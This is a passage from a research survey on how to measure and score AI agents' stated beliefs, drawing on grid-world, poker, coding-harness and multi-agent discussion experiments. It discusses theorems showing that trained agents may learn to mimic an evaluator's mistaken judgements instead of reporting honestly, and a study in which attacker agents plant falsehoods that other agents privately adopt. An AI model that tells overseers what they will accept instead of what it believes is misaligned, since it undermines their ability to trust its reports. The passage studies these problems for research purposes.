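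A language model condenses the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then reads a student's review and records whether the review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't address it. If the review doesn't address a point, the method treats this as a report of the base rate, which is how often the point holds in the instructor's reviews. A proper rule scores each point, and the total is a weighted average of these scores. Lu and colleagues adjust the rules, while keeping them proper, to bring the totals as close as possible to the instructors' marks.

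One of the rules in this literature, the V-shaped rule, shows how such a score discourages bluffing. Suppose an experimenter applied it to agents' written reports about file uploads, 20% of which fail. The scores would be:

| The agent's report | Upload failed | Upload succeeded | Expected score if the agent knows only the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| says it failed | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| says it succeeded | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
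| doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Making a claim improves an agent's score if it knows what happened, but not if it knows only the base rate. Correctly reporting the rare event earns more points than correctly reporting the common one.

The guarantee holds only if the language model reads the text correctly. Lu and colleagues' version also assumes that the writer is either certain about a point or knows only the base rate. That assumption fits their peer reviews, but an agent's report that an upload "probably" failed would need its own probability. Omissions are also harder to interpret outside peer grading. A coding agent that leaves out a successful upload because it seems too obvious to mention would score the same as one that did not know what happened.

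### When the key marks another question

A proper scoring rule favours honesty about the event recorded in the answer key, which may not be the event the agent had in mind. In the constructed example, the agent put a key in a red box and later saw it moved to a blue one. Asked "Where did you put the key?", it answers "red" with a probability of 0.95. Its Brier penalty is $(0.95-1)^2 = 0.0025$ if the answer is marked against the first box, but $(0.95-0)^2 = 0.9025$, or 361 times as much, if it is marked against the final box. An agent that had no idea and said 0.5 would get a penalty of 0.25 and look far better informed. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty rises from 0.05 to 3.00. Changing the scoring rule alters the size of the undeserved penalty, but only a better question or answer key can remove it.

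If the fault affects only some of the questions, it can look like overconfidence. Suppose an agent states 0.95 for each of many yes–no answers, and 95% of them are right under its own reading of the questions, but the answer key assumes a different reading of some questions, which reverses 10% of the marks. Only 86% of the answers will then match the key, and the average Brier score will rise from 0.0475 to 0.1285. The experimenter would report that the agent overstates its confidence by nine points, although it is well calibrated. Researchers can correct for marking errors statistically, but only if they know how often the errors occur.

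Models seldom warn that a question is faulty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes questions that leave out what they refer to, so a model has to guess. Of 471 attempted answers to these questions, only 27 included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing, and 52.0% were wrong. Doubt appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to fully specified questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An experimenter therefore can't rely on hedged answers to identify faulty questions.

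### Respondents without a payoff

The argument for proper scoring rules assumes that the respondent wants the best expected score. An agent answering a belief probe usually gains nothing from its score, and its answer does not change the model. Studies of people can assume that participants prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify any similar assumption about language models, or the assumption that a model would believe a promised reward.

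Properness still matters for comparing agents. Suppose two agents each have a belief of 0.7 about many claims, 70% of which are true. One states 0.7 and the other states 1.0. The exaggerating agent ranks first on absolute error, with 0.30 against 0.42, even if neither agent knows it is being scored. If a developer later uses the scores to train models or to choose between them, exaggeration will become more common.

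An experimenter can also state the rule in the prompt, but has to test whether the model follows it. Wang and colleagues told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was anything from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed. Stable confidence is desirable in a belief probe, because the probability that a door is open doesn't depend on the penalty for an error. But the models should have abstained more as the penalty rose, so they were not applying the confidence threshold for abstaining. When the researchers applied it for them, using each model's stated confidence, all ten models did better on the hard exam questions at penalties of 10 or more. All ten still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because their confidence was too high for the threshold to filter out enough errors.

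Moon separates the effect of the stated threshold from that of the surrounding wording in 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, the abstention rate was only 0.8 percentage points lower at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. Without it, the models abstained less at the higher threshold, and in one model up to 40% of the questions received inconsistent decisions, such as an abstention at a low threshold followed by an answer at a higher one. A model that held a fixed belief and followed the rule would never answer at a higher threshold after abstaining at a lower one.

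These models might have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* observes that a rule gives a model an incentive but not that knowledge. Moon therefore told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, they averaged 0.037, so a lack of self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Larger models may do better. According to Moon, four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

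The share of "unknown" answers to a belief probe may therefore depend more on how the prompt offers that option than on what the agent knows, so the line that offers it should be identical in every arm of an experiment. Asking for a probability and applying the threshold afterwards is usually more informative, but the probabilities may need recalibrating first. Moon asked a model, in a fresh chat, for the probability that its own answer was correct, then recalibrated that probability and applied a threshold. This worked well at a threshold of 0.5 when the recalibration used the test questions themselves. When the recalibration used a different set of questions, the method did worse at 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line. As another safeguard, the *I-CALM* prompt requires a model that says "I don't know" to give its best guess and its confidence in that guess, so the experimenter can see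 what it would have answered.

### What incentives do to people

Experimental economists have paid people for accurate beliefs for decades. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) note that proper scoring rules have generally done better than improper ones, and improper ones better than no payment. But they also show that explaining a proper rule in detail can make people less honest.

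Experimenters tested a version of the Brier score that rewards accuracy with a higher chance of winning a prize instead of more money, so that an honest report is the best choice even for people who dislike risk. They picked a red or a blue urn at random and told participants the probability of red. Participants then stated the chance that the urn was red, which for the first guess only meant repeating the number. Someone who reported $q$ won \$8 with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. When the true chance was 0.8, an honest report gave an 84% chance of winning overall. A report of 0.7 gave 83%, but it raised the chance of winning in the unlikely blue case from 36% to 51%. Many participants seem to have found that trade attractive.

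All participants were told that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning. Among those who also saw the exact chances, 41.5% of reports differed from the number they had been given, compared with 21.7% among those who did not. The extra errors tended towards 50%. In another group, participants learned the chances gradually from feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning reduced the rate to 32.5%, still well above the rate for participants who saw no numbers.

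This distortion can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment in which men were more confident than women about their rank in a contest, which helped to explain why more men chose to compete. The new experiment gave the same results when participants did not see the numerical details. When they did see them, the confidence gap disappeared and confidence no longer helped to explain who competed.

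*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre but reanalyses the original data, so it does not add an independent sample. A later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. A language model does not stand to win \$8, so the reason people hedge may not apply to it. An experimenter can still use the same design with agents by telling them a probability, asking for it back with and without the scoring details, and checking whether the details change the reports.

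Asking people what they believe can also affect their later choices. Yamin and colleagues cite Croson (2000), *Thinking like a game theorist*, on this point, a study of what makes people play as game theory predicts. A player who has to predict an opponent's move may start to reason strategically instead of acting on habit or goodwill. Changing the payment rule cannot prevent this, because the question itself prompts the reasoning. With language models, asking in a separate context avoids the problem.

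### Training a model to report its beliefs

During training, feedback does change the model, so a developer might hope to produce an honest model by rewarding right answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit to this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They study how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts its developers can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it names the value the agent considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful.

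This definition concerns a single best guess, whereas the Brier score needs a probability. The paper says that when true answers are rewarded, the best policy is to name the most likely value. This holds when the list of answers is finite, because the expected reward for an answer is then its probability. The paper also cites a proof that no scoring rule elicits the most likely value of a quantity, but the proof concerns continuous quantities such as an exact temperature, so both statements can be true.

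The theorems make strong assumptions. They assume that every question refers unambiguously to one variable, that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes directly. They also assume that the agent acts optimally however the probabilities in its environment shift. If such an agent has enough information, its honest answers match the true answers.

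The difficulty arises when the agent can judge something that its evaluator cannot. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and every label used in training is right. An agent can earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

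The first theorem assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes during training which the agent can learn to predict. Every sufficiently capable agent will then reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of answering honestly. Reversed marks like those described above would have this effect if an agent learned to predict which marks the key reverses. The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour some equally capable agents over others, it may still produce one that imitates the evaluator.

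The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not establish how likely a dishonest agent is, and training may well produce an honest one. It also does not rule out methods that choose between equally capable agents on other grounds, such as feedback based on a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. The theorems assume unambiguous questions, so solving this problem would not fix faulty wording. They matter most to an experimenter who wants to generalize from questions with checkable answers. The experimenter can check every answer in a known-state environment, but a model that does well there could still answer differently when nobody can check.

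## Experiments in environments whose true state is known

An experimenter can write a short program for each question that computes the correct answer from the simulator's record of the true state, so nobody has to label answers by hand. In the grid world built by Okcu and colleagues, the record consists of a fixed map, the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. To answer "is the cell immediately left of the agent a wall?", the program looks up one cell on the map. To answer "if you move left now, will you hit a wall?", it applies the rules of movement to the current state, so even questions about the future have exact answers.

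Even when the simulator gives the true state, the experimenter has to define the terms in the question. For example, locked doors in this world stop the agent just as walls do, so the definition has to specify whether walking into a locked door counts as hitting a wall.

### A grid that the agent can see in full

The grid measures 9 by 9 cells, of which 39 are walkable. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, and the task has 142 possible states. The agent runs on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. At every step the model receives the whole map as text and is told whether it has the key, but it gets no record of earlier steps. It then reasons and chooses one of four moves. The prompt contains everything about the current state, so the agent's evidence supports the true answer, and a wrong answer can't be a reasonable belief about something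 hidden.

Okcu and colleagues wrote 38 questions for this world. One asks whether the agent has the key, and another asks whether a door is open. Four ask about walls next to the agent, 12 ask whether the goal, key or door is next to it in a given direction, and 12 ask what a given move would lead to. These 30 questions can be answered only with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The other eight ask for coordinates.

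For 33 states from a set chosen to study failures, the researchers compared two ways of reading out an answer. The first takes one greedy answer, generated at temperature 0, and the second takes the most common of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. Each row covers 132 questions, four directions for each state:

| What the question asks about the adjacent cell | One greedy answer | Most common of ten samples |
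|---|---|---|
| Is it a wall? | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Is the goal there? | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Is the door there? | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Is the key there? | 67.4% | 97.0% |

In the last row, 43 of the 132 greedy answers about the key fail to match the reference, compared with four under repeated sampling. If every mismatch counted as a false belief, the false-belief rate would be 33% with greedy answers and 3% with repeated sampling.

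The greedy result is also worse than it looks. The grid has only one key, so at most one of the four directions can be right, and a program that always answered "no" would score at least 75%. At least ten of the 43 misses must therefore be about cells that did not contain the key. Comparing results with a constant answer is useful for any yes–no probe. Experimenters can also try to estimate the bias that the question itself induces and subtract it.

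If the model had written only one letter, its most likely letter would usually have been the most common one in ten samples. The large gap suggests that the model wrote some reasoning first and that the greedy version of this reasoning often went wrong. A greedy answer comes from just one of the many texts the model could have written, and it may not be the answer the model gives most often.

Repeated sampling can mislead too, because a majority vote hides disagreement. Suppose an agent gets a yes–no question right 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. The recorded error rate then depends on the rule:

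| Rule for recording an error | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer is wrong | 20% |
| Fewer than six of ten answers are right | 3% |
| Any of three answers is wrong | 49% |

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the third rule to test belief tracking. This rule suits a developer who needs an agent to be right every time. A majority vote suits tests of whether the model can extract a fact from its context at all. The average over single answers, sampled at the same temperature as the actions (0.7 in the grid world), most closely matches a claim about how often an acting agent is misinformed.

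### Correct answers and wrong moves

In the three cases where the agent walked into a wall and the model correctly reported that the way was blocked, Okcu and colleagues showed the model varying amounts of its original reasoning but not its move. The model therefore couldn't have been reacting to seeing its mistake. But three correct answers are not surprising, since the model gets at least 94% of wall questions right in the larger test. The cases also come from a set of 13 decisions selected mainly for their failures, so they don't show how often agents make moves that contradict what they can report.

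They also don't show what the model had worked out when it moved, because each report comes from a separate forward pass (a new run of the model's computation).

The same warning applies to their comparison with activation probes. For 15 states, they asked the model whether each of the four neighbouring cells was blocked, and also tried to decode this from the activations recorded during the original decision. The model's reports were right in all 60 cases, while the activation-based estimates were right in 51 before the model had reasoned and 53 afterwards. This doesn't make the reports a better guide to what the agent believed, because the model can work out the answer afresh from the map when asked. The probe relies on whatever trace of that fact was present during the decision, and may miss it.

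*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds the opposite in games with hidden information, where beliefs decoded from the models' activations are substantially more accurate than the models' own reports. The results may differ because the players had to infer the hidden facts from the course of the game, whereas the grid agent could look them up. Which method agrees better with the true state may therefore depend on the environment.

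For their measure of how far actions depart from beliefs, Okcu and colleagues use beliefs decoded from activations. Let $\hat q(s)$ be the decoded probability of state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value to the agent of the state that action $a$ leads to. The belief–action gap for the chosen action is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}[Q(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}[Q(s,a)],$$

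or how much better the agent could have done by its own lights, given what it believed. The researchers separate this from the value of removing the agent's uncertainty,

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}[Q(s,a')].$$

In the constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up has an expected value of 3.95, which is 1.48 higher. If the agent learned its true position before choosing, its expected value would be 5.34, a further gain of 1.39.

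After reasoning, the agent's actions matched the decoded beliefs better, and the average gap over all 3,194 decisions fell from 0.467 to 0.268. But the decoded beliefs became vaguer. The classifier's best guess at the agent's position was exactly right in 34.8% of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The values $Q$ are themselves estimates fitted to the agent's moves. In new states, they predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the fall in the gap may therefore reflect the better fit of $Q$ to the moves.

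The researchers also asked six questions about walls, the key and the door at 7,084 points in the model's reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed when the model settled on a move, rising from 82.8% to 83.0%. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. So most of these changes didn't come from a visible correction of these beliefs, although the model may have changed its mind about something the questions didn't cover, such as the best route.

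A related test shows why inserting questions into a live run is risky. The model usually switched to a different move when an added sentence named that move as correct. Even a neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

### Choosing a reference when something is hidden

When part of the environment is hidden, the evidence often fits several possible states, so a single answer should not be graded against the recorded state. Xu and colleagues instead ask for every possibility that the evidence leaves open. In one of their two tasks, a model sees a list of candidate rules and a series of number triples, each labelled according to whether it satisfies a hidden rule. Suppose the candidates are "ascending", "sum above 10" and "range at most 5". The triple (4, 5, 6) is labelled "yes", which fits all three. The triple (3, 8, 1) is labelled "no", which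 rules out "sum above 10" because its sum is 12. The correct answer is now both remaining rules, even though only one of them is the hidden rule. A program can compute the correct answer at every turn, and an agent gets no credit for guessing the hidden rule alone.

This design lets the researchers test whether a model keeps its answer when new evidence is redundant, revises it when earlier evidence is corrected, and ignores irrelevant text. In the rule task, the model Qwen3.5-9B failed the first test on 47.0% of items, the second on 60.0% and the third on 83.7%. These rates are higher than single-run rates would be because an item counts as failed if the model fails it in any of three runs. If failures were independent and equally likely on every item, a rate of 47% would correspond to about 19% for a single run.

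In many environments, such as poker, the remaining possibilities are not equally likely, so the reference has to be a probability. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker and compared them with two calculated references. The card-only reference counts the hands the opponent could hold given the visible cards. The strategy-aware reference also accounts for the opponent's actions.

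Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, shows how far such references can differ. Suppose the agent holds the queen, and the opponent holds the jack and bets. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, a player bets with a king three times as often as with a jack.

| What the reference takes into account | Probability that the opponent has the king |
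|---|---|
| The recorded state | 0 |
| The visible cards | 0.50 |
| The cards and a bet by an equilibrium player | 0.75 |
| The cards and a bet by someone who always bets | 0.50 |

An agent that answers 0.50 is exactly right by the card-only standard. It is also right if it knows that the opponent always bets, but if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, the agent has failed to learn from the bet. The answer alone doesn't show whether the agent has understood its opponent or ignored betting altogether.

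In the full-size game, Llama's beliefs were closer to the card-only reference than to the strategy-aware one. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model underuses evidence from the opponent's actions. A researcher who had calculated only the card-only reference would have found a smaller error and could have missed this weakness. However, the two distances differed by only 0.014 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017) on the Jensen–Shannon scale, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

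Their other results are stronger evidence of a problem. The changes in the model's beliefs were three to six times too large and had almost no correlation (about 0.06) with those the evidence justified. The model also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, where the reference gave 66%. This last comparison assumes that the model and the experimenters defined trash the same way. A model with a stricter definition would give a lower probability without being wrong about the cards.

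A strategy-aware reference is only as good as its assumptions about the opponent. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games, including Kuhn poker, against four kinds of opponent. After each move, a separate prompt asked the model for a probability distribution over the opponent's hidden state. The researchers compared the answer with the distribution that would be correct if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. Their measure was the total variation distance,

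$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|,$$

which is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal.

The models' average distances ranged from 0.250 to 0.288. Spreading the probability evenly would have given 0.34 to 0.35, but a program that never updated its starting probabilities would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23, better than any of the models. However, the reference is exact for only one of the four opponents. In the example above, an agent that realizes its opponent always bets receives a distance of 0.25, about the same as the models' average. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats a correct model of such an opponent as a deviation.

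This complicates the finding that the models' stated beliefs moved further from the equilibrium reference when they could read a transcript of recent hands. The longer prompt may have confused the models, or they may have learned something true about how their opponents played. The belief prompt told the models to assume an opponent that can't be exploited, which makes the equilibrium reference easier to defend. But an answer given under that assumption may not express what a model has concluded about its actual opponent.

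The study also reports errors in collecting and comparing the answers, even though the true state was known. Automatic checks withheld 57 of 180 belief scores, for example because an agent had seen too few different situations or had given the same belief and action in all of them. The researchers also tracked defects such as malformed beliefs and mismatched labels. Of the eight kinds that occurred, they traced two to the models, four to the measuring instrument and one to the way they had encoded the hidden state. They couldn't explain the remaining one.

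Experimenters can avoid modelling the opponent by asking for a probability and scoring it against the recorded fact with a proper scoring rule, since luck evens out over many answers. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) does this with the Brier score for a chess variant with hidden information. It compares the models with a baseline that gives each of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability. The baseline matters because a raw Brier score partly reflects how hard the hidden fact is to guess.

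Written beliefs need the same care. *Agent-BRACE* marks a claim as only partly correct if the fact is true but the agent's certainty is badly mismatched to the evidence. However, the judge's prompt includes the true state of the game and the claims but not the history of what the agent saw, so the judge can't reliably tell a justified "certain" from a lucky guess.

### Beliefs that go out of date

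In some simulations the world changes while the agent is working. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, study an agent that keeps a list of beliefs about such a world and can spend a step checking one of them. They call each check a "probe" and their method ENVPROBE, but here the agent questions the environment, whereas in a belief probe the experimenter questions the agent. Their main measure is world-state accuracy at the end of the run,

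$$A_H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{b_H^i=g_H^i\},$$

where $b_H^i$ is the agent's stored value for item $i$ at the final step $H$, $g_H^i$ is the true value, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. If an agent has the right value for four of ten items, its accuracy is 0.4.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini in three simulated worlds. One has objects that move and locks that change, another has a network of routes that open and close, and the third has software tools that depend on one another. ENVPROBE scores each of the agent's beliefs on its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since it was last checked and the agent's stated uncertainty about it. It then checks the belief with the highest total if that total is high enough and the budget allows.

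In the tool world, this gave an accuracy of 0.431, compared with 0.313 for checking at regular intervals. In the two spatial worlds, it gave 0.341, compared with 0.303 for regular checks. But an agent that made no checks has a reported accuracy of 0.387 in the spatial worlds, which conflicts with the paper's general claim that checking improves accuracy. This comparison is uncertain, because the results give two different figures, 0.352 and 0.303, for another policy in the same worlds, so the rows may cover different sets of runs.

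The scoring in the tool world also shows signs of a problem. Song and Cai calculated how often a check corrected a wrong belief. The rate was zero for ENVPROBE, even though it had apparently raised accuracy there by 12 percentage points. The rate was also zero for a policy that uses the true state to check only wrong beliefs. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the scorer and to items that had never been filled in, and they treat these rates as diagnostic only. An impossible or implausible result for a policy that knows the true state is a useful warning that the scoring needs repair.

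Better code also can't stop world-state accuracy from penalizing reasonable beliefs about things that changed unseen. In the spatial worlds, objects can move and routes can close independently of the agent's actions. A developer can use the measure to judge how dangerous it would be to rely on the agent's beliefs about the world. But to find out whether the agent interpreted its evidence correctly, an experimenter would need to mark each item against what the agent had last observed and what it knew about the rate of change.

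Accurate beliefs didn't guarantee success, either. When Song and Cai removed the agent's stated uncertainty from the ranking, accuracy in the tool world rose from 0.431 to 0.488, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Each check takes a step the agent could have used for the task.

### The software between the agent and the world

An agent knows its environment only through its harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. On the same task, one harness may run a command that fails and show the full error message, while another may block the command and report only that it was too risky. The agent receives different evidence in each case, so its beliefs ought to differ.

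*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) compares six harnesses on eight small coding tasks, with three random seeds each. Under each harness, the same model starts from the same record and forecasts how the task will develop over a set number of steps, without taking further actions. Each forecast includes the task's progress and risk, the likely type of failure, the constraints that apply, some numerical predictions and the recommended next action. Yi and Song then measure how far the forecast under each harness differs from the forecast under a harness that shows everything.

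The overall distances for forecasts of one to eight steps range from 0.387 to 0.479 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study compares the forecasts with each other and not with what actually happened, so these distances don't measure false beliefs. Much of the distance may come from wording. Constraints and recommended actions make up 30% of the score, and the forecasts differ almost completely on both at every length. For the harness that blocks risky commands, these two parts account for 0.300 of the total distance of 0.408 at five steps.

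The scoring program does some standardization and then compares only the first eight tokens, or pieces of text, of each recommended action, so "Run the failing test again" and "Repeat the test that failed" would probably count as different actions. In a set of longer forecasts, the distance between recommended actions was 1.000, the highest possible value, at every length. But when the researchers sorted recommendations into six broad types, the rate of disagreement ranged from 0.321 to 0.601 across the harnesses. Comparing repeated runs of the same harness with different seeds would help show how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation in wording.

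The harness still has some effect on the parts of the score that depend less on free text. At five steps, the combined distance for progress, type of failure and numerical predictions was 0.257 for the harness that gives structured summaries and about 0.15 for three of the others. That harness had the largest overall distance under all three sets of weights that Yi and Song tried, although the order of the others changed. A saved context used for a belief probe therefore has to contain exactly what the harness showed the model. If an experimenter reconstructs it from a fuller log, the answers may describe a better-informed agent than the one that acted.

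### From toy worlds to real tasks

A high score in a known-state environment shows that the question, the answer format and the marking can work together, and that the model can produce the fact from its context when asked. A low score is harder to interpret, because the question, the format, the marking or the model may be at fault. A told-state control, in which the experimenter states the fact to the agent before asking about it, helps separate these causes.

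A probe that works in a toy world may not work as well elsewhere. The grid agent could read every relevant fact in its current prompt, but an agent that has worked on a software project for hours has to recover facts from a long history, parts of which may have been corrected or removed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that models' belief updates drifted away from the ideal as games went on. In repeated games, updates decoded from Llama 3.1 70B began at about the right size and later became too small. Testing a probe only on the first few steps of a run would not reveal this kind of drift.

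Results can change even within one toy world. Kingston and colleagues found that a model's action never varied with the situation in 16 of 46 test conditions at temperature 0, but in only 5 at temperature 0.2. The distances between stated beliefs and the reference barely changed, so the belief results were less sensitive to temperature than the action results. But the distances varied widely between games. For the model version with the best results, they ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 in Kuhn poker and reached 0.65 in the bidding game Goofspiel.

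Yi and Song found a similar difference between their small coding tasks and Terminal-Bench, a set of more realistic command-line tasks. Showing the model a full log of earlier repairs increased the distance between forecasts by 0.131 on the small tasks but only 0.007 on Terminal-Bench. The size of such an effect in one environment may therefore be a poor guide to its size in another.

The simulated facts are also unusually clear. A grid cell either is a wall or isn't, and the simulator has a complete list of cells, whereas no such list exists for a working web service. Finally, the questions in these experiments are about cards, keys and locks, and an agent has no obvious reason to hide what it knows about them. A model that accurately reports the position of a key may still answer inaccurately when asked whether it broke a rule or deleted a file.

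## Experiments that ask the same question in different words

An experimenter who doubts a question can re-ask it in different words by taking the saved context from a finished run, replacing only the question at the end, and having the same model answer again. The agent's history, the model, its settings and the marking all stay the same, so a systematic difference between the two sets of answers comes from the wording. The test takes little compute because the run isn't repeated, and it works outside known-state environments because the experimenter doesn't need to know what the agent really believed.

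If answers vary from sample to sample, some will change even when the question does not, so the experimenter should also repeat the original question. If 6% of answers change when the original question is repeated and 15% change when it is reworded, only the additional 9 percentage points are evidence that the wording affects the answers.

How to interpret different answers depends on whether the two questions have the same right answer. "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open at the moment?" have the same right answer, so an agent that answers them differently has got one of them wrong. But a careful agent may give different answers to "What do you think?" and "What did the group decide?", because its own view can differ from the group's decision. In that case, comparing the answers helps to show which of these an ambiguous original question was measuring.

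### Planted falsehoods in a group discussion

Huang and colleagues used re-asking to test the private probes in their 16-round discussions among ten agents. None, one or three of the agents were attackers who argued for a planted false answer, and the others were not warned that anyone might mislead them. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The experiment covered six models and 143 factual questions, which the researchers had screened so that models rarely gave the planted answer on their own.

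After the last round, an average of 0.6% of these ordinary agents gave the planted answer in private with no attacker, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three. Not knowing the facts doesn't explain this, because on one set of questions Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the facts beforehand. With three attackers, HY3 still ended with the false answer on 25% of those facts and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%.

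The study's main claim is that most of the damage doesn't show in agents' messages. With three attackers, once at least one of them had spoken, agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their messages. The two measurements differ in format, since an agent can change the subject in a chat but has to answer the private probe. That difference can't explain the whole gap, though, because agents with the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9% of their messages, while agents with the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3%.

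Another possible cause, that agents changed their minds between speaking and being probed, seems to explain little of the effect. In 87.7% of the turns where an agent gave a false private answer after the round, it had already given that answer before the round. In turns with no other message between the agent's own and the probe, agents with the false answer still hedged or ignored the claim 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 57.8% overall.

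The remaining possible explanation was the probe's wording. The original probe told agents, "Base your answer on your knowledge and what was discussed," which an agent could take as a request to sum up the discussion. The prompt also labelled the agent's own earlier messages "You", so an agent that had publicly given in to a false answer might repeat it to stay consistent.

Because the private answers never entered the discussion, Huang and colleagues could rebuild each prompt from the logs. They compared 8,840 rebuilt prompts with the originals, and all of them matched exactly. They then re-asked agents about 20 questions for each combination of model and question set. These are the results after the last round with three attackers:

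| What the probe asked for | False answers | Original false answers that stayed false |
|---|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion (original) | 58.8% | – |
| The agent's own answer | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| The agent's own answer, with its earlier messages no longer labelled "You" | 53.9% | 86.4% |
| The answer the group had settled on | 61.5% | 89.6% |

(The original rate here is 58.8% instead of 60.5% because it covers only the re-asked sample.)

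When asked for their own view, agents went back to the true answer in 9.1% of the cases where they had first given the false one. Most of the false answers therefore did not depend on the ambiguous instruction. Removing the "You" labels made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that agents were only being consistent with what they had said in public.

More answers changed than the net fall of 5.7 points suggests. If 86.4% of the original 58.8% stayed false, they account for about 51 points of the new rate, and the other 2 points or so must come from agents whose original answer was not false. With the group question, slightly more of the original false answers stayed false, about 53 points, but roughly 9 points were added because some agents with the true answer reported that the group had settled on the false one. The two rates alone don't show these changes, so an experimenter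 who re-asks should also publish how many answers changed each way.

Agents who gave the true answer as their own but attributed the false one to the group treated the two questions differently. But 92.4% of the agents whose own answer was false also said the group had settled on that answer. In those cases, an agent would give the same reply whether it was stating its own view or still summing up the discussion, so re-asking cannot show which it was doing.

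The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Original question | Own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 69.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.4% | 57.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 66.4% | 66.9% |

Gemma looked slightly easier to mislead than Mistral under the original wording, but 12 points harder to mislead under the new wording. A developer who chose between them based on the first probe might have picked the wrong one.

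A single LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had labelled all the answers, so the researchers checked its labels by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel 200 private answers. After weighting to match the full set, the two judges agreed on 87.5%. Adjusting for their disagreements lowers the full-sample rate from 60.5% to 57.8%. If this correction and the effect of the wording are additive, the rate would be about 52%, still far above 0.6%.

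The gap between private and public answers also remains. The new wording cut the false-answer rate by about a tenth, and the same cut would lower 51.6% to about 47%, still more than twice the rate of public endorsement. The exact size of the effect is less certain. The own-answer question isn't neutral either, since it includes the phrase "may agree or disagree with what was discussed", so it is safer to treat 53% to 59% as a range that depends on the wording than to take 53% as the true rate.

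### In role and out of role

Huang and colleagues' agents kept their personas, such as historian or teacher, when they answered the new questions, so "you yourself" could still mean the character. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared probes that keep an agent in its role with one that takes it out of that role. The agents play doctors who see the same child one after another and share a medical record. The child developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms soon after an infection, and specialists disagree about whether infections can cause such symptoms. After each consultation, the experimenters pause the simulation and question the agent without adding anything to the dialogue.

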